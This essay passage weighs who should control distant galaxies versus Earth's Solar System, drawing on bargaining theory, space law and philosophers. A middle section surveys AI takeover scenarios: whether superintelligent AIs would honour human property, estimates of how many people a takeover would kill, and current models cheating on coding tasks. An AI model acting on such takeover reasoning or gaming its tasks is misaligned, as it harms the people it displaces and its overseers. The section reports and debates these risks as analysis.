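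The limit assumes that buyers pay with assets that exist now. If the economy grows a thousandfold and settlers want galaxies more than anything else, they could offer far more. Present fortunes could also lose their share of a much larger economy, or the sales could go unenforced. The estimate is useful mainly because even a low price could be a lot of money to most people.

### Bargaining before or after people grow rich

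The same bargaining rule can give different results at different times. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that if Nash bargaining took place now, many people might get most of what they want from comforts that require few resources on a cosmic scale. Once people are very rich, they already have those comforts, and any remaining wants may be linear in resources and much harder to satisfy.

The mixed formula from the previous section, ln *c* + *ax*, supports this argument less than it seems to. Someone bargaining by that formula would count the linear wish from the start, however poor they were. If an equal share of all reachable stars is at stake, comfort makes up most of the possible gain only when *a* is below about 10⁻³². For anyone with a stronger linear wish, bargaining early hardly changes what they should ask for. The argument is stronger as a claim about psychology, since very few people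 today have thought about what they would do with a billionth galaxy, and they are unlikely to bargain hard for something they haven't noticed they want.

Ignorance can also make people fairer. *Better Futures* points out that people don't yet know what they would want after long reflection, so they might now accept a widely supported way of deciding that they would reject later, once they knew whether it favoured them.

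Biological people have another reason to bargain early, because the result depends on who has power and on what would happen without an agreement. Today they own almost everything near Earth. If AI systems later do most of the work and control most of the resources, biological people could have little bargaining power. On the other hand, people who sell early may accept a low price and regret it if they later want distant galaxies.

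### Threats

A threat changes the bargain by making one side worse off if there is no deal. Suppose that biological people own everything near Earth and half of the distant galaxies. In the model they have 100.5 points and the settlers have 50, and no trade would help both sides. The settlers then commit to ruining everything near Earth unless they get the remaining galaxies. Refusing would leave biological people with only their half of the galaxies, which is worth 0.5 points to them, so the Nash solution gives the settlers every distant galaxy. Biological people end up with 100 points, a loss of only half a point by their own values.

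Because biological humans care so little about galaxies, others can easily rob them of their share. The humans then get nothing for it, when they might have gotten a great deal in a fair sale.

Threats can also target people's moral concerns. In an example from Forethought, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice can demand resources from Bob by threatening to mistreat lots of animals. Someone on Earth whose only wish for distant space is that nobody suffers there would be vulnerable in the same way, and might give up things they need at home to prevent cruelty there.

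Some parties might carry out their threats. *Better Futures* considers a future in which executed threats use up 1% of all resources. If good and bad things count equally, the future loses about 2% of its possible value, 1% because those resources produce nothing good and 1% because they produce something bad. If bad things count a hundred times as much as good things, the future as a whole is worse than nothing.

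Laws against extortion would help, but it is hard to say exactly what they should forbid. For example, Bob may lawfully tell Alice that he will be sad unless she gives him money, even if his sadness would distress her. Moorhouse and MacAskill aren't sure that everyone would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented the worst threats, and they say they haven't studied the problem in much depth.

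### When both sides want the same galaxies

The gains in the model come entirely from the two sides wanting different things. If the local side also valued distant resources at 100 and near ones at 1, the two scores would always add up to 101, so any gain for one side would be an equal loss for the other.

Moorhouse and MacAskill expect this to be a common problem between people with linear preferences. Such people can sometimes get around it with a hybrid good, which serves two sets of values at once. For example, people who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom might create a society whose members are both blissful and wise. But similar values can make bargaining harder. If Annie and Bob both want as much worship as possible, but of different gods, they may have less to offer each other than either has to offer Claudia, who cares about the environment.

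Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) calculates that even an ideal hybrid could at most double what two owners with a galaxy each get, since neither can do better than having both galaxies used exactly as they would like. A hundredfold gain would require a hybrid that is nearly ideal under a hundred different sets of values.

None of this prevents a deal between settlers with linear preferences and people who just want to live well near Earth. A deal becomes difficult when people on Earth also want as many galaxies as possible, or want something done with all of them.

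### Goods that many people want

Forethought has a more hopeful answer for people with linear preferences, based on moral public goods. These are things many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming. Suppose a million people own a galaxy each. Each values simulated copies of themselves a thousand times as much as happy civilisations, and doesn't care about anyone else's copies. Acting separately, they all fill their galaxies with copies of themselves. But if they all agree to create happy civilisations instead, each person gets a million galaxies' worth of something they value a thousandth as much, and is a thousand times better off.

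In a second example, people have a total of $100 trillion to spend. They want personal comforts, which have diminishing returns, as well as copies of themselves and a shared good. Each person values a dollar spent on their own copies five billion times as much as a dollar spent on the shared good.

| Who decides | Comforts | Copies of themselves | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person who owns everything | $400 | almost $100 trillion | $0 |
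| 10 billion people, each acting alone | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people acting together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

When ten billion people agree to give together, each dollar that one person gives brings the shared good ten billion dollars, which is enough to outweigh the five-billionfold preference for copies. If fewer than five billion people joined the agreement, the shared good would get nothing.

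Exclusion could therefore harm people on Earth even if they only wanted the settlers to use the galaxies well. A handful of owners who held all the galaxies would have little reason to create happy civilisations, even if they cared about such civilisations as much as everyone else did.

Getting billions of people to fund a shared good is hard because each would prefer to let the others pay. Forethought modelled contracts that take effect only if 90% of people sign. With 100 million people who value the shared good at 0.1% as much as their private spending, the contract succeeds 99% of the time. If they value it at 0.001% as much, it succeeds only 0.001% of the time, although success would give each person benefits worth $900 for a payment of $1. People might also alter their own minds to stop caring about the shared good, so that nobody would ask them to contribute. Forethought therefore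 prefers governments that can tax people and spend the money on goods that voters choose.

A few owners, or even one, may also have a reason to pay for the shared good. Evidential cooperation in large worlds is the idea that your choice is evidence of what similar minds elsewhere in a vast universe will choose. An owner who pays then has reason to expect many others to do the same, without any contract. This depends on a disputed theory of rational choice and on how similar those minds are.

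The argument could also fail because people don't respond to prices the way it assumes. People who learn that a charity does an enormous amount of good per dollar very rarely give a larger share of their income. If people always spend a fixed share of their money on moral goods, they won't spend more when an agreement makes those goods ten billion times cheaper.

Not everyone will like what a majority agrees to fund, either. Forethought worries that people might fund excessive punishment of wrongdoers or turn large parts of space into nature reserves, which it considers worthless. People on Earth who want the galaxies left wild would welcome the reserves, but they could do little to bring them about if they had no galaxies to contribute and no vote on the taxes.

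## Strategic arguments about the safety of people who stay on Earth

An agreement about who gets the galaxies protects people on Earth only if the settlers still honor it after they have become much stronger. If the settlers might break it, even people who want little need power, because whoever controls everything else can take what they have.

### Whether ownership lasts without force

Lermen argues against galactic property rights on the grounds that a land title is an entry in a government database and holds only while someone with enough force backs it. The Aztecs had plenty of gold but couldn't stop the Spanish from taking it. Lermen expects a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human, to have at least as large an advantage over everyone as the Spanish had. Even if it obeyed the letter of the law, it could talk people into signing their property away. Several such AIs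 might respect each other's property, since that often takes fewer resources than war, but they wouldn't need to include humans.

Alexander, who thinks the old economic order could survive, expects companies to tell a superintelligence to serve its users, obey national law and defer to a corporate board, much as they would tell an AI that does the work of a good remote worker. He thinks AI would advance from that level to superintelligence too quickly for anyone to replace the rules. A chief executive who wanted the AI to obey him alone would need his safety staff to help him secretly, and Alexander points out that several of OpenAI's earlier safety teams criticised its head, Sam Altman, then quit and founded competitors. Other commenters reply that current models still cheat on programming tasks, so they haven't really absorbed their instructions. They also say that a whole company might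 agree to serve itself at everyone else's expense.

Lermen and Alexander agree that a disobedient AI would leave people with nothing, but they disagree about whether AIs will obey. If AIs uphold property rights, someone's house on Earth is safe whether or not they also own a galaxy. Otherwise, owning more property would make people safer only if they could turn it into force.

Some people argue that AIs would protect human property out of self-interest, because an AI that helped to rob humans might set a precedent for robbing AIs. Societies don't confiscate the savings of everyone over eighty, partly because younger people would worry that they were next. But most people hope to reach eighty, while no AI expects to become a biological human. AIs could easily rob humans without fearing that the same would happen to them.

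### Moravec's plan for a human Earth

The roboticist Hans Moravec proposed keeping Earth for biological people while machines took space. The Futurist's *Robots* (1999) summarises the version in his book *Robot*. In it, fully automated companies that people own only in name compete to please human customers, and they mine asteroids and build factories across the Solar System. By about 2050 everybody can enjoy a long and comfortable retirement, though Moravec muses that they might be like animals in a nature preserve, or pets.

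Taxes on the robot companies were to pay for all this. In Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, Moravec suggests lowering the retirement age step by step until it reaches birth. A company that settled in a country would owe taxes to the people living there, and something like the United Nations or the World Bank would protect countries too weak to demand these taxes themselves.

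In *Superhumanism*, a 1995 profile of Moravec, the journalist Charles Platt asked what would make the companies pay. Moravec answered that people would write the law into the machines' programs, including clauses that forced dangerously large companies to break themselves up. If a company malfunctioned and went rogue, the law-abiding ones would suppress it through economic pressure or physical force. Platt objected that this was a second set of rules for robots that had broken the first, and that the system still looked unstable. "It is unstable," Moravec agreed, and he said everything would depend on how well people wrote the laws.

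Space makes enforcement harder. Each company on Earth controls its operations in space, but if the company goes bankrupt, no one is left to control its research division there. Moravec calls the resulting machines "superintelligent wildlife" and expects them to evolve quickly, turn all the nearby materials into more machines and use all the available sunlight. He told Blair that the machines closest to Earth, hemmed in by those farther out, would gradually convert themselves into almost pure computer. An expanding bubble of this "cyberspace" would then absorb planets and biospheres and recreate their inhabitants as simulations.

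Moravec thinks the simulated inhabitants would be safer than before, because powerful minds would value them. But people who wanted to keep their bodies would have lost what the plan was meant to protect. The plan is weak because its police are companies tied to Earth, while the machines they may have to fight have the rest of the Solar System. It could work if the police stopped unsupervised machines from ever getting established in space, but to do that they would have to control the whole Solar System.

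### The cost of sparing Earth

Earth intercepts about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light. Some enthusiasts for rapid AI development conclude that superintelligent AIs would leave Earth alone because they would have so much else to use. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, replied in 2024 that the same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77, and Arnault won't send you $77 just because he can afford it. AIs that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would have to leave a gap for sunlight to reach Earth, and an AI that didn't care about anything on Earth would have no reason to leave one.

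People might not be able to buy the sunlight instead. The economic principle of comparative advantage says that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky points out that it doesn't guarantee that the weaker party can earn enough to live on, or that trading with them is more profitable than taking their land. Nate Soares, in *But why would the AI kill us?*, adds that the number of horses fell dramatically after the car arrived, and that the remaining horses are there because some people like them.

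Soares also argues that an indifferent AI could use both Earth and the Sun, so it wouldn't have to choose between them. It would have a further reason to get rid of people, because anyone who has built one superintelligence might build another.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, objected in a comment on Soares's post that this leaves out how little kindness an AI would need to spare people. He estimates that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. A trillionth of humanity's yearly income is about $100, and societies spend far more than that on aims as minor as treating fictional characters well. Guarding against a rival AI built by humans would also take few resources for an advanced civilisation. Very slight concern for people could therefore be enough to save them. Trade with someone else who cared about them, such as aliens the AI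 expected to meet, could also be enough.

The two sides agree more than they seem to. Yudkowsky says he was only disputing the idea that the Solar System's size makes an uncaring AI safe, and he grants that an AI that wanted to keep people alive could easily do it. Christiano agrees that an AI might kill everyone, and puts the chance that a takeover would kill billions of people at around 50%. The two sides disagree about how likely an AI is to care slightly about people. Soares thinks making an AI care a tiny bit is almost as hard as making it fully share human values, while Christiano thinks minds usually have messy preferences, which could include a little concern for people.

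Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published by Redwood Research, supports Christiano's estimate of how much AIs would lose by keeping people alive. Greenblatt thinks doing so would probably delay the AIs' expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. If three galaxies out of 20 billion are lost each year, as Ord estimates, a year's delay would lose the AIs about one galaxy in seven billion.

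That is what an AI with no rivals and no hurry would give up. The Sun matters much more to AIs racing each other. It is only one of 4 × 10²⁰ reachable stars, but as *on eating the sun* notes, it contains the vast majority of the mass within four light years, and the next star is 4.25 light years away. An AI that gave up the Sun would give up nearly everything it could reach for several years, and it might never catch up with rivals that used the Sun.

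Greenblatt estimates that AIs are about 85% likely to care slightly about people, but that there is about a 20% chance this concern would fail to prevent deaths from industrial growth. It could fail because the AIs are impatient, can't coordinate during a race, or never act on such a minor aim. He also expects deaths from the takeover itself, since killing people may help a fairly weak AI to win. He guesses that if AIs took power against their developers' intentions, about half of the people now alive would die, and the chance of extinction would be about 25%. Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, instead expects either relatively few deaths or extinction, because people would fight back unless they lost power almost instantly.

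### What slight concern would protect

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* is more optimistic about life after AIs have taken over. Factory-farmed animals suffer because people want something from them, but the essay argues that superintelligent AIs would have no use for humans. If the AIs kept people alive at all, they would have no reason to treat them badly, and could give them the best life possible with whatever resources they set aside. The essay compares this to how people might treat an existing civilisation of intelligent octopuses, which most of us presumably wouldn't want to wipe out if sparing it was safe and took few resources. It argues that the danger lies mainly in the transition, before the AIs have an overwhelming advantage.

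A commenter calls this a fragile balance, because people would die out if AIs valued them slightly less than other uses of the same resources, and would have a real share of power if AIs valued them slightly more. Another points to the treatment of indigenous peoples as a bad sign for how AIs that learn from human behaviour would treat people.

Even an AI that cared slightly about humans might not preserve biological life. Redwood Research estimates that preserving Earth would take less than a billionth of an AI's resources, but that keeping people alive only as software might take around a trillionth. An intermediate option would be to destroy the biosphere and keep people in a shelter. Yudkowsky notes that human bodies run on about 100 watts each, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, which is only one part in 200,000 of the sunlight reaching Earth. *Permanent Disempowerment is the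 Baseline* allows that a stingy superintelligence might not even scan people's brains, and could restart humanity later from genetic data and internet archives, in which case everyone now alive would still die.

People who want to keep their bodies and their planet therefore need more than a general wish for humanity to survive. In a comment on *on eating the sun*, one reader expects that even a vaguely democratic government would leave the Sun alone, because the vast majority of people would probably want to go on living physically on Earth. That desire is a good reason to want power over what happens in the Solar System, but not a reason to want a galaxy as distant as Andromeda.

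### Whether a weak defender can be safe

In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler claims that defence can be stable even when resources are very unequal, so one party's wealth need not threaten another's security. He doesn't argue for the claim there, and says the subject needs further investigation. If he is right, people with the Solar System could let others have everything else and still be safe.

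The political scientist Daniel Deudney comes close to the opposite view in his book *Dark Skies* (2020), which argues against colonising space. Anyone who can steer an asteroid away from Earth can also steer one towards it. Deudney expects colonies to become independent powers with their own quarrels. Their inhabitants may eventually become different species with little sympathy for people on Earth. He would rather put off large-scale settlement and use space to protect the planet.

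Drexler's claim holds only if defence takes far fewer resources than attack, or if an attack would use more resources than the attacker could gain. Deudney's holds only if attackers have weapons that a planet can't reliably stop, and some reason to use them. The physics of impacts favours Deudney, at least for Earth, because anyone who can settle other galaxies can also wreck a planet. An asteroid 10 kilometres wide, about the size of the one that wiped out the dinosaurs, would hit at 20 kilometres a second with roughly 2.6 × 10²³ joules. One of Armstrong and Sandberg's 500-ton craft would carry slightly more than that at 99% of light speed. The Sun gives off that much energy in less than a thousandth of a second. At the same speed, even their 30-gram replicator would carry as much energy as four million tons of TNT.

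Defenders would have some advantages too. At 99% of light speed, a gram of dust would hit the incoming craft with the energy of about 130,000 tons of TNT, so people who saw it coming could try to scatter dust in its path. They could also spread out across millions of movable habitats, which would make them very hard to kill all at once. Earth can't move out of the way, so Drexler's claim is more plausible for a population scattered around the Solar System than for one that stays on Earth.

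How much territory people need for defence depends on how much harder it is to attack than to defend. Suppose an attacker has to use *k* times as many resources as the defender to win. People with the Sun's output would be safe from any enemy with the output of fewer than *k* Suns. If *k* is 1,000, an alliance controlling all the stars within about 40 light years could defeat them. To be safe from everyone else combined, people would need at least 1/(*k* + 1) of all the resources either side could use, which is about 0.1% if *k* is 1,000. If *k* is a trillion, the Sun's output would be enough to defend against the rest of the Milky Way.

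Nobody knows what *k* is, but if it is low, people have a security reason to want many more stars, or to stop others from settling them. If Deudney is right, though, owning the stars might not help for long, because even colonies founded by people from Earth could turn against it. That would give people a stronger reason to want a veto over settlement than to want a share in it.

### How far away a threat can be

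Light from the launch of a distant attacker's weapons would reach Earth before the weapons did, so people could have some warning if their telescopes were pointed at the right place. The table doesn't include the time the weapons take to accelerate.

| Starting point | Distance (light years) | Travel time at 50% of light speed | Travel time at 99% of light speed | Most warning possible at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
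| Nearest star | 4.25 | 8.5 years | 4.3 years | 16 days |
| A star fairly nearby | 100 | 200 years | 101 years | 1 year |
| Far side of the Milky Way | 75,000 | 150,000 years | 76,000 years | 760 years |
| Andromeda | 2.5 million | 5 million years | 2.5 million years | 25,000 years |

A laser attack would arrive without warning, but laser beams spread out as they travel. To focus infrared light on a spot the size of Earth, an attacker at the nearest star would need a mirror about 8 kilometres wide. An attacker in Andromeda would need one about 4.5 million kilometres wide, more than three times the width of the Sun. They would also have to aim using light that left Earth 2.5 million years earlier, and their beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive, by which time anyone living in a movable habitat would have moved away.

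Unless cosmic expansion stops accelerating, settlers who go past Ord's point of no return can never harm people on Earth or help them. That point lies at half the radius of the reachable universe, about 8 billion light years away for anything travelling at light speed and closer for anything slower. About 17.5 billion of the 20 billion reachable galaxies are beyond it.

The other 2.5 billion galaxies pose very little threat. Settlers near the limit would have to send their attack almost as soon as they arrived, because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying them farther away. An attack from a billion light years away would take more than a billion years, and by then the brightening Sun will have endangered life on Earth anyway. After somewhat more than a hundred billion years, only the Local Group will still be in range. It includes the Milky Way, Andromeda and dozens of smaller galaxies,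 all bound together by gravity.

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* treats even 1,000 years as a short time for humanity to wait before creating superintelligence. So few galaxies move out of reach each year that people who want both safety and galaxies would lose little by waiting that long.

### How much territory security requires

Security gives people who stay near Earth a strong claim to control what happens in the Solar System. An enemy there could block their sunlight, divert asteroids towards Earth or launch an attack that would arrive within hours. People may not need to own the whole Solar System, since other beings could mine asteroids under rules that people could enforce. But if people had a right only to Earth, they would depend on their neighbours' goodwill.

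The claim is also fairly strong for the nearest stars. Attacks from there could arrive within a human lifetime, with only days or months of warning. People wouldn't need to live around those stars. They might be safe enough if nobody else built up large forces there, or if they could inspect what others were building.

For the rest of the Milky Way and the Local Group, the claim depends on how strong defence is and how far ahead people plan. If defence is weak, an enemy who controls one star can destroy Earth, so it matters little if the enemy controls a hundred billion. If defence is strong, people may need to hold only a small share of the stars from which they could be attacked, or none. Larger holdings matter most in between, where an attacker can win by using many times more resources than the defender. Someone who hopes to live for millions of years has more reason to worry about this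 than someone who expects to live for a hundred.

Security gives people almost no reason to want galaxies beyond the Local Group for themselves. They might want claims on those galaxies to trade for protection closer to home, but a stronger party might simply demand the claims, as the earlier example of threats showed.

Owning more stars wouldn't remove the need to trust machines. Biological people can't guard even the asteroid belt in person, so AIs or digital minds would have to guard their territory for them. If people could make those guards loyal, they might use the same methods to constrain the settlers' probes before launch, and would then have less need to own the probes' destinations. If they couldn't, every star they acquired would make their own guards more dangerous.

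## Legal and philosophical arguments about who may decide

Suppose the settlers of other galaxies never threaten Earth, where people live long, comfortable lives with plenty of energy. Nobody asked the people on Earth before the probes left, and they have no share of those galaxies or influence over them. But they would never have used the galaxies, so it isn't obvious that anyone has wronged them.

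People can be wronged by losing something they would never have used. An official who removes a woman from the electoral register wrongs her even if she has never voted and never would. But a stranger who collects driftwood from a beach she never visits does not wrong her. Much of the dispute is about whether distant galaxies are more like the vote or the driftwood.

### What space law offers

The main law here is the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which more than a hundred countries have joined. Article I requires countries to explore and use space "for the benefit and in the interests of all countries", and leaves all of them free to go there. Article II bars countries from making any part of space their own by claiming, using or occupying it. Neither article is limited to the Solar System, so on paper both also apply to the Andromeda galaxy.

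The treaty has no rule for dividing anything up, although Article I sounds like it promises each country a share. Azevedo (2023), in *Regulating Space Resource Activities*, cites the argument that opening a place to everyone makes countries equal only formally, because only those with the means to get there can take anything from it. For example, a country without ships has the same right to fish the open ocean as any other country but can't use it.

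The treaty offers slightly more to people who want a say. According to LegaCarta, a database of trade treaties, the preamble's phrase "the common interest of all mankind" is grounds for every country to take a full part in decisions about space. The binding articles require less. Under Article IX, countries must have "due regard" for each other's interests, but they have to consult each other only about harmful interference with activities in space, and people who stay on Earth may have no such activities. Under Article XII, countries must let each other inspect their bases on other worlds, but only reciprocally, and a country with no bases has little to offer in return.

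Article 11 of the *Agreement Governing the Activities of States on the Moon* (1979), or Moon Agreement, makes the Moon and its natural resources "the common heritage of mankind". No country, company or person can own the ground or the resources still in it. Once mining is about to become feasible, members must set up an international system to manage it and share the benefits equitably, with special consideration for developing countries and countries that helped to explore the Moon. Members would therefore have a say in how mining is managed as well as a share of the benefits. The same rules cover the other planets and the asteroids, but nothing outside the Solar System.

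Few countries have accepted these terms. The United Nations lists 17 parties, and the United States, Russia and China aren't among them. In January 2023 Saudi Arabia announced that it was leaving, less than six months after it signed the rival Artemis Accords. According to McGill University's *The Moon Agreement*, no country had withdrawn from a UN space treaty before.

NASA's *Artemis Accords* (2020) are political commitments that aren't legally binding. In October 2026, Vietnam became the 78th country to sign them, according to NASA. Signatories agree that extracting resources in space isn't in itself the national appropriation forbidden by Article II of the Outer Space Treaty. On this reading, a company can't own an asteroid but can own the metal it extracts, much as a fishing boat owns its catch without owning the sea.

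The comparison works less well for settlers who use up the whole asteroid. Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty, people keep ownership of whatever they build on another world. If a replicator turned an entire asteroid into machines, its operator could own everything that had been there without claiming the asteroid. O'Brien (2021), in *Exclusion or Sharing?*, interprets Article II very differently, concluding that it makes outer space a common-pool resource, a stock that everyone may draw on and that shrinks as people take from it. That reading suits joint rules much better than first come, first served.

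Governments haven't settled who may decide how space resources are used. A United Nations working group is drafting principles for their use and hopes to reach consensus by 2027. But in 2026 the American delegation told a United Nations committee that the world needs no further binding agreements on the fundamental issues. The Artemis Accords don't cover distant space. According to *The Artemis Accords and International Space Law*, they apply to the Moon, Mars, comets and asteroids, along with certain orbits and routes between them.

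All these agreements assume that countries on Earth will control whatever goes into space. Under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, a country must authorise and continuously supervise what its companies do there. A country would wait eight and a half years for a reply to a question it sent to a probe at the nearest star, and would never get one from a probe past Ord's point of no return. Taken literally, Article VI would forbid a country to let a company launch such a probe, which would rule out settling most of the reachable universe. Lawyers could also read it as requiring only as much supervision as physics allows.

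The treaty's drafters also did not plan for probes that build other probes. A machine assembled in Andromeda would not have been launched from Earth, so it isn't clear which country, if any, would be responsible for it. An AI that broke away from its makers would have no country and would not have signed the treaty. Even a government that wanted to ignore the rules could leave the treaty with a year's notice, far less time than the journey would take.

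### Having enough

Harry Frankfurt (1987), in *Equality as a Moral Ideal*, argues that people should have enough, and that it doesn't matter in itself whether they have the same amount. He imagines ten people who each need five units of something to survive, when there are only forty units. If everyone got an equal share of four units, all ten would die, but giving five units each to eight people could save those eight.

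Frankfurt thinks that if everyone has enough, "it would be of no moral consequence whether some had more than others." He counts a person as having enough money if they are content with what they have, or if it would be reasonable for them to be, even if they might accept more. Most people in Bain and Bongiorno's survey could imagine an ideal life on $10 million or less, so they would probably have enough in this sense on a well-supplied Earth. On Frankfurt's view, they would then have no complaint about how much anyone else has.

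It is hard to say how much is enough. *Having Too Much* (Robeyns 2023) quotes the philosopher Paula Casal's objection that the view that people should have enough stays plausible only by "remaining vague about the critical threshold". Having much less than the owners of galaxies would not by itself mean that people on Earth were poor or lacked enough. Robeyns explains that if poverty just means having much less than others, some people will be poor even in an affluent utopia, and no amount of progress can fix it.

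Frankfurt's threshold for having enough depends on how long people's supplies have to last. If attempts to protect Earth from the ageing Sun failed, people who had enough for a billion years would then have far too little. His view can therefore support a claim to a nearby star as a refuge, but not to a galaxy.

The view is harder to defend when the resources are a windfall. Suppose everyone on Earth already has enough when a huge, unowned fortune turns up, and an official gives all of it to her cousin. Nobody needed the money, but most people would think the official had treated them unfairly. The 20 billion reachable galaxies are also a windfall, since nobody made them. If the settlers have no better reason for keeping them all than the official has for favouring her cousin, keeping them seems unfair to people on Earth, even if those people are comfortable.

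Frankfurt also accepts that unequal wealth can be bad for other reasons, such as its effects on political influence. His argument is about how much people have, so it can't show that they have no right to a vote.

### Enough and as good

John Locke argues in *Two Treatises of Government* (1689) that people come to own things in nature by working on them, as long as they leave "enough, and as good" for others. Philosophers call this condition the Lockean proviso. In Locke's example, a man who takes a long drink from a river doesn't harm anyone, because a whole river of the same water is left.

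Settlers who took every other galaxy would leave people on Earth with enough, but with nothing as good left to claim. It also isn't clear how much the settlers' work would entitle them to own. Robert Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, asks whether an astronaut who clears a patch of ground on Mars comes to own the patch, the whole planet or the whole uninhabited universe. Landing a probe on one asteroid raises the same question about the rest of its galaxy.

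Nozick points out that Locke's condition, taken strictly, would forbid anyone from owning anything that will run out. Whoever takes the last galaxy leaves none for others, so nobody may take it. Taking the second-to-last galaxy is then also wrong, because it leaves others with none they may rightfully take, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first.

He therefore uses a weaker version, under which people may take something unowned as long as nobody ends up worse off than if it had stayed open for everyone to use. People who would never use distant galaxies have no complaint under this rule. They might be better off, since the settlers could send back useful discoveries.

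Emergencies limit what owners may do with their property. Nozick says that if every water hole in a desert dries up except one, its owner can't charge whatever he likes for the water. By the same reasoning, settlers who owned all the nearby stars would have to take in people from Earth if the Solar System became uninhabitable. People from Earth would then have a right to refuge, but not to a share of the settlers' resources or a say in how they are used.

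G. A. Cohen (1995), in *Self-Ownership, Freedom, and Equality*, objects that Nozick compares private ownership only with a world in which nobody owns the thing. People who seem no worse off in that comparison may have lost a great deal compared with other possible arrangements. The same exclusion can look quite different:

| What would have happened otherwise | What someone on Earth loses through exclusion |
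|---|---|
| Nobody uses the galaxies | Nothing |
| Each living person gets an equal share | 2.4 galaxies, worth $600 to $60,000 at the earlier prices |
| Everyone owns the galaxies together, and nobody may use them without general agreement | A veto, and whatever the settlers would have given in exchange for dropping it |

The choice between these depends on who owned the galaxies before anyone got there. The first row is the natural comparison if nobody did, and one of the others is if they belonged equally to everyone. Settlers can reply that they made the journey and did the work, but they would have started with technology that people on Earth had built up over centuries, so arriving first isn't wholly their own achievement. Joint ownership could also let one person out of 8.3 billion stop everyone else, which a majority vote would avoid.

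Colonial history is also a reason to be careful about saying that people would never use something. Locke described much of America as waste land, and colonists used similar arguments to take land from people who hunted and farmed on it in ways that Europeans didn't count as use. Distant galaxies are different, since people on Earth have never lived in them or depended on them. But it is still suspicious when people who want to take something decide that others have no use for it.

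### Living on someone else's goodwill

In *Republicanism*, Philip Pettit (1997) argues that domination, or being at someone else's mercy, makes people unfree even if nobody ever interferes with them. His usual example is a slave whose kind master lets him do as he likes. Pettit considers the slave unfree because this permission depends on the master's mood, so the slave has to keep him happy, watch for signs of anger and avoid saying the wrong thing.

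People on a well-supplied Earth could be in the same position. If settlers controlled the space around the Sun, they could block the sunlight or stop diverting asteroids whenever they chose. The settlers might never do either, but people on Earth would know they could, and would have good reason not to annoy them. Moravec's comparison with pets fits this case well, since many pets live comfortably but none can object to their owners' decisions.

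People are under someone's power only if they are within that person's reach. Pettit's argument, like the argument from security, therefore supports a strong claim to control what happens in the Solar System, a fairly strong claim to limit what happens around the nearest stars, and hardly any claim to distant galaxies.

More wealth wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. In Pettit's view, power stops being domination when the people subject to it can force those who hold it to respect their interests. A slave whose master gives him a bigger house is still not free until the law protects him from his master. Similarly, people on Earth would gain more from rules that bind the settlers, and from courts or machines able to enforce those rules, than from owning a thousand galaxies they couldn't defend.

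Some critics object that a theory like Pettit's implies domination almost everywhere, because there is nearly always some group that could overpower you if its members joined forces. The problem is worse with superintelligent settlers because, if they are strong enough, no human law can guarantee that they will obey it. Someone who accepts Pettit's argument must then either oppose creating such beings or settle for safeguards that make interference very unlikely instead of impossible.

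The argument also applies in reverse. Digital minds that wanted to leave would depend on biological people's goodwill if those people could veto every launch. If digital minds can be free or unfree, biological people with an unlimited veto would dominate them in just the way Pettit objects to. A veto that people could use only for stated reasons, with a court to hear appeals, would be easier to defend.

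### Wealth that no longer helps its owner

Robeyns defends limitarianism, the view that nobody should have more resources than they need to flourish fully. She calls anything above that level surplus money. Its owner may want it very much, but in her view it adds nothing to how well their life goes, so they have no moral claim to keep it when others need it.

This seems to support the argument that exclusion does people little harm. If a person can flourish fully on a small part of the Sun's output, they lose nothing important by not having a galaxy.

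But the settlers and the owners of galaxies have surpluses too, and Robeyns thinks surpluses are dangerous because rich people can spend them on politics without giving up anything they need. She describes four ways that money becomes political power, which she takes from the philosopher Thomas Christiano. Rich people can fund politicians who then feel indebted to them. They can influence who gets to stand for office. They can buy newspapers, lobbyists and think tanks to change what others believe. And if they own large companies, they can threaten to move them abroad when voters pass laws they dislike.

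The last of these would be easy to repeat in space. A company that ran most of the Solar System's industry could threaten to move it to another star. The others depend on the owner being close to Earth. Someone who leaves for a galaxy beyond the point of no return can't fund a think tank back home. The greater danger would come from people who stayed on Earth and held legal title to five million galaxies, because they could sell some and spend the money on elections.

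Robeyns considers Dean Machin's proposal to let the superrich choose between paying a 100% tax on wealth above a certain level and giving up some of their political rights. She doubts that it would be enough. A billionaire without a vote could still fund research that supports his views and meet ministers socially. A similar bargain might work better with settlers, who could keep their galaxies if they left and took no further part in Earth's politics. Once they had left, the distance would make it hard for them to interfere.

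Her other main argument is that surplus money should go to people in urgent need. It applies only if there is extreme poverty, other serious disadvantage, or an urgent collective problem that money could help solve. The first two would be gone on a well-supplied Earth. But if some digital minds lived in misery, this argument would be a reason to use surplus galaxies to help them, and biological people would have no special claim.

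It is also unclear where the limit would lie for a digital mind. Robeyns compares a disabled person who needs an electric wheelchair with someone who buys a fancy scooter for fun. The two may cost the same, but only the wheelchair is a need. A digital mind that seeks the output of a whole star might need it or merely want it, and nobody knows how to tell which. If such minds can keep flourishing more as they grow, they might have no surplus.

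### Whether contentment settles the matter

If people on Earth are asked decades later whether they mind going without the galaxies, and nearly all say no, this might only show that they have got used to it. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster discusses the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they must be sour. People's wants often shrink to fit what they can get, usually without their noticing, and philosophers call the results adaptive preferences. Amartya Sen made a similar point about people in lasting poverty, who may learn to take pleasure in very small things.

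If the division of space caused people's contentment, their contentment can't show that the division was fair. Otherwise, anyone could justify taking something by waiting until the victims stopped wanting it.

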